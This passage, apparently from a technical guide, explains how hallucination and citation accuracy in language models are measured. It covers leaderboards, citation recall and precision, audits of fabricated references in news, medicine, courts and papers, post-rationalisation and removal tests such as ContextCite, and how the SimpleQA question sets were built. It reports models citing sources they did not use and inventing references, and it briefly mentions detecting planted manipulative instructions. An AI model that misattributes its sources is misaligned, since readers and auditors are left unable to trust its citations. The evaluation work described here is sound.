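One possible explanation is that newer models write longer summaries, which have more chances to contain an error. The formula for the rate per answer gives a rough test of this. If all models made errors at the same rate per claim, a model with a rate of 6.5% would make only about 17% more claims per summary than one with 5.6%, while a model with 19.2% would make about 3.7 times as many. The limit on length doesn't rule this out, because a summary of a 1,000-word article could have 50 words or 200. But for length to be the whole explanation, a model at the top of the range would have to write much longer summaries than GPT-4.1, and this can be checked because Vectara also records the average length of each model's summaries.

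Newer models may also add true background facts that the document doesn't contain, such as Ruth Calder's name in a summary of the footbridge leaflet. Vectara's instructions forbid such additions, so it is fair to count them as errors. However, they are less harmful than a wrong date, and the published rate doesn't separate the two.

Across the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on FACTS Parametric, the test of answers from memory, tended to score slightly higher on FACTS Grounding too (the correlation is about +0.3). If knowledge were the main cause of departures from documents, the correlation should be negative, although 15 models are too few to establish a trend. Gemini 3 Pro does fit that explanation, since it does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but worse with documents.

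Vectara points out that many of the models with rates above 10% are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. One of these is DeepSeek-R1, while the same company's DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the best. The results from FACTS Grounding are mixed. The reasoning model o3 scored 9 points below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do reason and were near the top. These models differ in other ways too, so a better test would give the same model the same articles with reasoning on and then off.

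The judge's mistakes could also widen the gaps between models, but only if its error rates differ from model to model. If HHEM had the same keep rate and catch rate for every model, its mistakes would narrow the gaps. The rates may well differ, though. Godbole and Jia found that checkers tend to reject supported claims that are worded differently from the source. A model that paraphrases freely could therefore get more false alarms than one that copies whole sentences.

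The two leaderboards also rank models differently. GPT-4.1 has a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on Vectara's leaderboard, but scored 24 points lower than GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding. The leaderboards use different tasks and different judges, and either difference could explain the reversal. Vectara's figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that newer models are generally worse at keeping to documents.

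Someone would have to read a sample of flagged summaries from each model and sort the flags into contradictions, true additions, false additions and mistakes by the judge to separate these explanations. They would also have to read a sample of summaries that passed to find what the judge missed. Only Vectara can do this with its private articles, but an organisation choosing a model can do it with its own documents.

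### Tests of finished work

Some tests give the model a realistic task based on documents and grade the result. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which tests legal work, is especially strict and gives no credit for a task if the response contains even one material hallucination. A memo that met every other requirement would still score zero if it relied on a clause that isn't in the contract.

This resembles the rule in FACTS Grounding that one unsupported claim fails an answer, but the word "material" limits it to errors that matter. A wrong deadline in a memo could be material because it could cause a client to lose a case, while a wrong job title for a witness might not be. Graders have to decide which errors are material, and they may reasonably disagree. A model can also lose marks for weak analysis or missing points without making anything up, so the score is not a hallucination rate.

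## Checking that citations exist and support the text

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard give the model a document, but a research tool finds its own sources and attaches citations to its sentences, so there is more to check. The cited work may not exist, the link may lead to a different page, or the page may cover the right subject without supporting the sentence. A page can also support a sentence that the model wrote from memory, so checking for support doesn't show whether the model used the page.

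### The steps in order

It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because nobody can read a work that doesn't exist.

| Step | What a program can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the cited work exist? | Look up the title or identifier in catalogues | Search for works that the catalogues don't cover |
| 2. Do the author, title and date match? | Compare the citation with the catalogue record | Decide whether a difference is a slip or an invention |
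| 3. Does the link open? | Request the page and look for an archived copy | Try pages that block programs or require payment |
| 4. Does the page back the sentence? | Run a checker | Settle doubtful cases and important claims |
| 5. Is the quotation exact? | Search the page for the quoted words | Confirm that the words mean the same in context |
| 6. Is the source fit for the purpose? | Flag old or retracted works | Make the decision |

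The first two steps are easiest in fields with good catalogues. PubMed lists about 37 million medical works and gives each a number, so a program can look up the number and compare the record with the citation. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked the references in published papers this way in *Fabricated citations*. One reference, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", didn't match the title on record, probably because someone had shortened a long title about people with intellectual disabilities. The researchers used a language model to separate mistakes like this from made-up references. They called a reference fabricated only if its title was also missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

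Invented references often have real parts. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* page describes a journal editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references didn't exist or listed the wrong journal or author. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written, so searching only for the author's name wouldn't have revealed the error.

A citation can also be too vague to check. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers sorted the references that five models gave in answers about a childhood operation. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 references, but 34 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to find it. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were verifiable.

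A link that doesn't open may be dead, invented or blocked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page existed but has gone offline. If it has none, they count the address as hallucinated, which wrongly includes any real page the archive never saved. They leave out pages that return a "forbidden" message, because 99.7% of those they tested opened in an ordinary browser.

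The checkers described earlier can help decide whether a page supports a sentence, with the error rates given there. They need the full page, but a program often gets only an abstract or the part that is free to read. Finding an exact quotation is easier, as long as the program ignores differences in spacing and quotation marks. But an accurate quotation can still mislead, for example if the model leaves out the sentence in which a judge rejects the quoted argument.

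Whether a source is suitable depends on what the user plans to do. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists study design, date, population and institutional authority as things to consider. A trial in adults might fully support a sentence about a drug's safety but still be the wrong source for a parent deciding on a child's dose.

### Citation recall and citation precision

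Citation recall and citation precision measure how well citations support an answer. Recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both scores for human graders. It used the "According to the source" test from Rashkin and colleagues, which already allowed several passages to support a claim together.

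In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the scoring in a test called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) by using an entailment model instead of human graders. A sentence scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise it scores 0. Overall recall is the average across all sentences.

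For precision, a citation scores 0 if its sentence failed on recall. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that both of these are true:

- The cited passage doesn't support the sentence by itself.
- The sentence's other citations still support it when this one is removed.

All other citations score 1, and precision is the average over all citations.

Suppose a model writes four sentences about the Mill Lane footbridge with six citations. The newspaper report and the obituary of Ruth Calder are new sources, as invented as the rest:

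| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth Calder designed the Mill Lane footbridge, which opened in May 1964." | Minutes: the opening date. Obituary: the designer. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "It is 84 metres long and has no steps." | Leaflet: both facts. Minutes: neither. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "Calder joined the county council in 1959." | Obituary: this fact. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
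| "The bridge replaced a ford and won a design award." | Newspaper report: the ford, but no award. | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Both sources for the first sentence count toward precision because they fully support it only together. The newspaper report doesn't count, although it supports half of the last sentence. If the model had left that citation out, recall would have stayed at 75% and precision would have risen to 4/5, or 80%, but the reader would have had less evidence for the sentence.

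Liu and colleagues' rules give the same scores for this answer, but the two methods can differ. Suppose the model also cites the newspaper report for the first sentence, and the report gives the opening date. The minutes and the report now contain the same fact, so the sentence is still fully supported if either one is removed. ALCE therefore counts both as irrelevant, and precision falls to 3/7, or 43%. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a citation that supports part of a sentence counts if the citations together support all of it and none does so alone. All three citations for the first sentence therefore count, and precision is 5/7, or 71%.

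Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises some partial support. They kept the rule because they knew of no model that could recognise partial support reliably. ALCE's judgments matched those of human graders 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision. The graders accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

An answer can score high without being useful. Gao and colleagues tried returning the first two sentences of the top search result with a citation to that result. These excerpts scored 98.7% on both measures but contained fewer than half as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT's replies. The scores also don't measure whether the cited sources are right.

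In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people grade answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, using 1,450 questions for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These products have since closed or changed a great deal, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

### Audits of news answers

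In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was meant to be easy, because pasting any excerpt into Google brought up the original article in the first three results.

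The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites instead of the originals. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations. The test covers only whether a tool can identify a work and link to it, not whether the cited page supports a sentence. Also, few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt they already have.

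A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covered ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, and journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

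Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. The full report by the EBU and BBC puts Gemini's rate of sourcing problems at 72% and each of the other assistants' rates below 25%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The sourcing figure also isn't comparable with citation precision, because an answer with no source counts as a sourcing problem but has no citations to check for precision.

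ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, in February 2025, to 37% in the comparable part of the new study.

### Audits of research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Rao and colleagues tested the links from ten models, most released in 2025 or earlier. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed to open, and 3.0% to 13.3% also had no archived copy. Google's deep research agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates. It gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 21 that didn't open.

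The archive helps explain why links fail. About 65% of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an out-of-date index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no failed links that had once worked, so these models probably invented theirs. Fresher search results would help with outdated links but not with invented ones.

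Rao and colleagues also released a small program that tests links, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. GPT-5.1's share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged. A working link isn't enough, since a model can replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the sentence.

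Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the pages as well as the links. They had 14 models write reports, then used a judge to decide whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
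| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations nearly always lead to a working page on the right subject, so missing support is easy to overlook. But the last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence without a citation, including any it wasn't meant to support. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand and don't give its error rates. They describe a set of 130 questions, but the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30.

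Letting the models search more lowered the share of supported facts. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links barely changed. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Grading reports of a fixed length would help separate the two explanations.

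### Audits of medical citations

Medical audits show that confirming a cited work exists isn't enough. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, sources with valid links didn't always fully support the statements, even when the models searched before answering.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked whether 4,863 citations existed and supported the claims they were cited for. Research agents had given these citations in answers to open biomedical questions. Only about 35 of them, or 0.7%, had invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the real works didn't support the claim. One model, GLM-5.1, invented 15.3% of its identifiers, a much higher share than the other models. Most of those were registration numbers for clinical trials.

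The 15.9% could be too high or too low. The judge read only each work's title and abstract, so it could have rejected claims that the full text supports. It also put partly supported claims in a separate category, whereas Onweller and colleagues' judge would have failed them, which may be one reason the failure rate is so much lower than in their study. The main judge was GLM-5.1, one of the models under test.

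Some citations combine the details of one work with the identifier of another. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 reviews of heart research with web search on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the problem references, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article, and only 0.6% were complete fabrications.

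A program can catch this kind of error by comparing the title in the citation with the title on record. Shin and colleagues tested an automated method on 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. The checkers tested on LLM-AggreFact did far worse, but deciding whether a page supports a claim is much harder than matching a reference to its record.

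Studies that require every detail to match find more errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines were fully correct. A typing error counted the same as a wrong title, and only one medical student graded each answer. The study didn't test whether the cited works were relevant, so the share of usable citations could be lower.

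### Fabricated citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers supplied what appeared to be copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that they were sanctioned partly for standing by the citations after the court had questioned them. The case shows why citations should be checked in an independent database instead of with the model that produced them.

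Charlotin, who teaches AI and law, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI. It listed 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. Hobbs and Hinson report that it had reached 2,292 by November 2026. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves.

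In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found fabricated cases, wrong citations, quotations of law that didn't exist and misstatements of real law across eleven filings. Looking up the case names would have caught only some of these errors.

Courts have begun to require these checks. In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ordered a litigant named Moore to declare in future filings whether she had used generative AI and to verify that every cited case existed. Two months later it ruled in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, apparently its second case involving false AI-generated material, according to Colorado Politics (2026). In September 2026 the court proposed a general rule that, according to Hobbs and Hinson, would require anyone who prepares a filing with generative AI to verify its authorities, quotations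 and citations. The rule would also cover invented quotations attributed to real cases, which the order to Moore did not.

### Fabricated references in papers and reports

Topaz and colleagues looked for fabricated references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

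Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and found the method was right 91% of the time, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may not be fabricated. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many fabrications the method missed. They also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number, and an invented reference is less likely to have one. So the true total is probably higher.

Language models may not be responsible for all of the increase. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* mentions two other possible causes: more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and changes in which journals the database covers. It also cites reviews that found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, so careless referencing isn't new.

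Editors disagree about what to do with these papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference because its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, as they might be in one paper where 18 of 30 references appear to be fake. Topaz thinks a correction may be enough for the 91% of affected papers that had only one or two, if these are incidental. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers at the time of the audit. The preprint server arXiv now threatens to ban authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources, according to The Decoder.

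The problem extends beyond journals. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) reported that a publication on AI by the consultancy KPMG was full of AI hallucinations.

### Why counts of caught cases are not error rates

Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because that requires a known number of citations and a check on each one. A fake citation enters the database only if the lawyer or litigant filing it fails to catch it, an opponent or judge catches it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many fake citations courts miss.

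The count can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain a fake citation, and courts catch 10% of those. The database gains 200 cases. The next year, only 1% of the same number of documents contain fake citations, but judges have learned to look for them and catch 30%. The database gains 300 cases, although the error rate has halved.

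UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a study by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of legal research tools' answers to test questions. No lawyer had checked these answers, so estimating the share of court filings that contain hallucinations would also require knowing how often lawyers use the tools and how many errors they correct.

Topaz and colleagues came closer to measuring a rate, because they checked every reference they could match to a record. They found about one fabrication per 24,000 references in published papers. People chose most of those references themselves, and an author or editor may have removed other fabrications before publication. The rate is far below the 30% to 69% that earlier studies found in references written by language models, and below the 0.7% in *OpenBioRQ*. These figures are compatible because each comes from a different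 set of references at a different stage of checking.

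## Finding out which source the model used

A citation can support a sentence even if the model didn't get the sentence from the cited source. If someone asks a model to name the capital of Germany and gives it search results, it will probably write "Berlin" and cite a page that agrees. The model may have taken the answer from that page, or it may have produced the answer from what it learned in training and then cited a page that matched. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way.

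In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Citation recall and precision test only for support. Post-rationalisation means adding a matching source to an answer that came from the model's memory.

### When the difference matters

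Someone who only wants to know when the Mill Lane footbridge opened doesn't need a faithful citation. If the council's minutes give the same date as the model's answer, it doesn't matter whether the model took the date from the minutes or from its training data.

Someone correcting a bad source needs to know which source the model used. Suppose a council's chatbot gives the opening year as 1962 and cites the visitor leaflet. Staff correct the leaflet, but if the model took the year from the walking website or from memory, the chatbot will still get it wrong. An auditor investigating why a medical assistant recommended a particular dose has a similar problem, because the answer may have come from old training text instead of the current guideline it cites.

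Faithfulness also matters for payment and copyright. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes dividing the revenue from AI summaries among documents according to what each contributed. Paying for citations that merely agree with the summary could send the money to the wrong publisher. A matching citation is also weak evidence for a publisher trying to show that a system used its articles without permission.

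Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that if a model misreads a passage, finding the passage that led to its sentence also shows what it misread. A search for supporting text may find nothing, because no passage supports the mistake.

### Testing whether citations follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from documents and cite them. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

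A few matching words can therefore lead the model to cite a document. But the test used planted phrases, which ordinary documents don't contain, so it doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then inserted four words from the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

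The planted words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model might have been following its instructions, because it was told to answer from the passages and the altered passage does contain the planted words.

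Changing a fact in the retrieved passages is a more direct test of whether an answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory.

Six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters took 1.2% to 15.7% of their claims from memory. The four largest still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims. The largest model took 8.5% of its claims from memory when the dates in the passages were moved by 2 to 5 years, and 17.6% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. The smaller changes probably give the better estimate, because a model may reject an absurd date from a passage it would otherwise have used.

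An entailment model used as a checker couldn't identify which claims came from memory. A better checker might have done so, because the altered passages contradicted those claims. In ordinary use, the cited passage agrees with the claim, so even a perfect check for support wouldn't show where the claim came from.

### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determines whether it adds a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They copied internal values from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured whether this made the model more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation instead of a full stop.

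For a question about the capital of Uganda, the important values included those at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, but changing the values at that one word could restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They concluded that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question.

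Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% also restored over 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. However, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to identify the relevant one. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The study covered one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time. It did not trace how the model produced its answers, so it doesn't show how often they came from memory.

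### The removal test

To find out whether a particular passage affected a sentence, a program can remove the passage and measure how far the probability of the sentence falls. It keeps the sentence fixed and calculates how likely the model would be to write it with and without the passage:

drop = ln(probability with all passages) − ln(probability without this passage)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. This test needs the model's probabilities, which developers of the leading commercial models often don't provide. The evidence-removal test for checkers is similar, but it measures whether a verdict changes.

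Suppose a model receives three passages about the footbridge. The council's minutes and a newspaper report both give the opening date, and an obituary names the designer. These are invented probabilities for two sentences in the answer:

| Passages supplied | "Ruth Calder designed the bridge." | "The bridge opened in May 1964." |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All except the obituary | 0.04 | 0.90 |
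| All except the minutes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All except the newspaper report | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Only the obituary | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Removing the obituary lowers the log-probability of the first sentence by ln(0.80/0.04), or about 3.0. Removing either of the other passages doesn't change it, so the designer's name depends on the obituary.

For the second sentence, removing any one passage changes nothing, but removing the minutes and the newspaper report together causes a drop of ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The date therefore depends on these two passages, either of which is enough. Removing passages only one at a time could wrongly suggest that the model had remembered the date.

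The Shapley value is one way to share the credit, averaging the effect of adding each passage over every order in which the passages could be added. The minutes and the newspaper report would each get half of the 2.9, and the obituary would get nothing. *Fair Document Valuation* presents this split as an incentive to publish unique material, although it also reduces the share of a newspaper whose story others have copied.

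The number of possible combinations grows from eight with three passages to more than a million with 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the exact calculation as feasible only for a small number of documents.

### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates each sentence's effect from a small number of random combinations:

1. The program splits the supplied passages into sentences.
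2. It removes a random selection, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying, and calculates the probability p that the model would still write the original statement. It repeats this with different selections, for example 32 times.
3. It converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
4. It fits the model ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, where d is the number of sentences and each x is 1 if that sentence was present and 0 if it was not. The weight w is the sentence's score.

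The fitting method, lasso, pushes most weights to zero. This makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It is also why 32 selections can be enough even for a long text. In one example, removing sentences one at a time would have taken 98 calculations, one for each sentence in the text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 selections take 32 times as much computation as generating the original answer. The calculations can run at the same time, and one set of selections works for every statement in the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to remove passages one at a time, partly by using a smaller model to narrow down the candidates, but loses some accuracy.

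ContextCite can also help an auditor find text that someone planted to manipulate a model. In tests with two kinds of attack, it ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

The linear model is less accurate when some passages are copies. Fitted without lasso to all eight combinations in the footbridge example, it would give the minutes and the newspaper report equal weights, which is better than the zeros from removing one passage at a time. But it would predict a probability of 0.97 for the date with both passages and 0.71 with only one, when the true figure is 0.90 either way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few selections out of the fitting and checking how well the model predicts them, which would reveal a poor fit like this.

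### OmniTrace

Repeated runs take a lot of computation, especially for audio and video. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes a word. It adds up the attention each passage receives in the last third of the model's layers as the model writes its answer. This requires no extra runs, but it needs access to the model's internal values.

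The researchers tested OmniTrace by hiding the passages it selected and measuring how much the answer's probability fell, compared with hiding the same number at random. For document questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received 15 passages and images. Hiding the ones OmniTrace selected had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of those the model cited. It also had 95% of the effect of hiding those chosen by a method that removed passages and images one at a time, which took 16 extra runs per question.

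The result did not hold for MiniCPM-o 4.5, where the cited documents mattered more than those OmniTrace selected. Adjusting the attention weights for that model greatly improved the results, but this required removal data from the same model, which must be collected before the method saves any work.

Asking for citations can change the answer. Telling Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite the relevant seconds of a video lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 55.3%. The same instruction lowered MiniCPM-o 4.5's accuracy only from 77.0% to 75.7%. An auditor who asks a question again to get citations may therefore get citations for a different answer. The Qwen model also repeated the example span from the instructions in 32 of the 120 audio answers in which it cited a time span.

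### Objections to removal tests

Removing text can lower the probability simply because the resulting input is unlike anything the model saw in training. Yan and colleagues found that replacing a random passage with averaged internal codes reduced the log-probability by 1.70 per token, whichever passage they chose, while using blank tokens reduced it by only 0.03. They therefore hid text with blanks and compared every result with the result of hiding random passages, which separates most of the effect of the strange input from the effect of the missing information.

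Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John is in Boston, Charlie is in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but if the sentence about Charlie is deleted, it refers to John. Deleting whole passages avoids many of these problems but identifies the source less precisely.

An answer can also depend on a passage indirectly. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then gives the person's age, the age follows from the first sentence. The test leaves that sentence in place, so removing the source for the birth year may not change the age. Testing the two sentences together would show that the age also depends on the source.

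Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found another copy of a required fact for 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, often in a sentence that repeated a number from a chart. They then tested four models on questions chosen partly because the required facts had copies. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers removed the marked evidence, but not when they removed every copy.

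Finding the copies automatically and removing them together closed 78% of the gap between removing only the marked evidence and removing every known copy. Removing the copies together can show that an answer depends on a fact in the documents, but not which copy the model read.

Some facts require two passages. If one page names the senior engineer and another credits the senior engineer with the design, removing either could cause the full drop. A Shapley value would split the credit equally, as it does for two copies. Shapley values alone therefore can't show whether both passages are needed or either one would be enough, so someone has to compare the results of removing them separately and together.

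Removal tests are also poor at telling whether a model relied on its memory or on the passages. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing passages one at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages averaged 0.79, but the method raised too many false alarms to be useful for flagging citations.

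A model may use a passage even when it could have answered without it. One model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. So even if a model gives an answer a high probability without the passages, that doesn't prove the answer came from memory.

The simplest way to test whether a bad source caused an error is to correct the source and ask the question again. If the chatbot still gives 1962 after staff correct the leaflet, they can check the other passages it received for the same error. If none of them contains the wrong year, the model probably learned it in training, and correcting more documents may not help.

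## Building a set of questions with known answers

All the checks so far start with a model's answer and look for evidence about it. With a known-answer set, the tester settles the answer first and then asks the model the question. Most of the work goes into the questions, because a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question can cost a model points for a correct reply. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the topics.
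2. Take facts about them from authoritative sources.
3. Turn each fact into a question with one short answer that won't change.
4. Have other people find the answer independently.
5. Remove questions that are too easy.
6. Keep some of the questions private.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind SAFE, describe how OpenAI built the SimpleQA question set in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found problems with that set and cut it down. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set that software wrote for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

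| | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,326 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Who wrote them | People OpenAI recruited | Taken from SimpleQA | A program using GPT-5 |
| Who can see them | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone can see 10% |

### Topics and sources

The topics determine what a score can be used for. Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, because people in those fields increasingly use language models and need precise facts. SimpleQA is closer to a general quiz, and its writers had more freedom. As a result, 119 of its questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. A model that gets all of these right scores 2.8 percentage points higher than if it had got them all wrong, which is more than the gap between many pairs of models.

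Haas and colleagues think the writers' incentives caused the repetition. It is quicker to write ten questions from one page than to find ten pages. They kept only one question from each source page, then used two measures of similarity to find questions that resembled each other. In all, they removed 3,326 questions:

| Reason for removal | Questions |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
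| Closely resembled another question | 431 |
| The source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 |
| Too many on the same topic or with the same type of answer | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources disagreed | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

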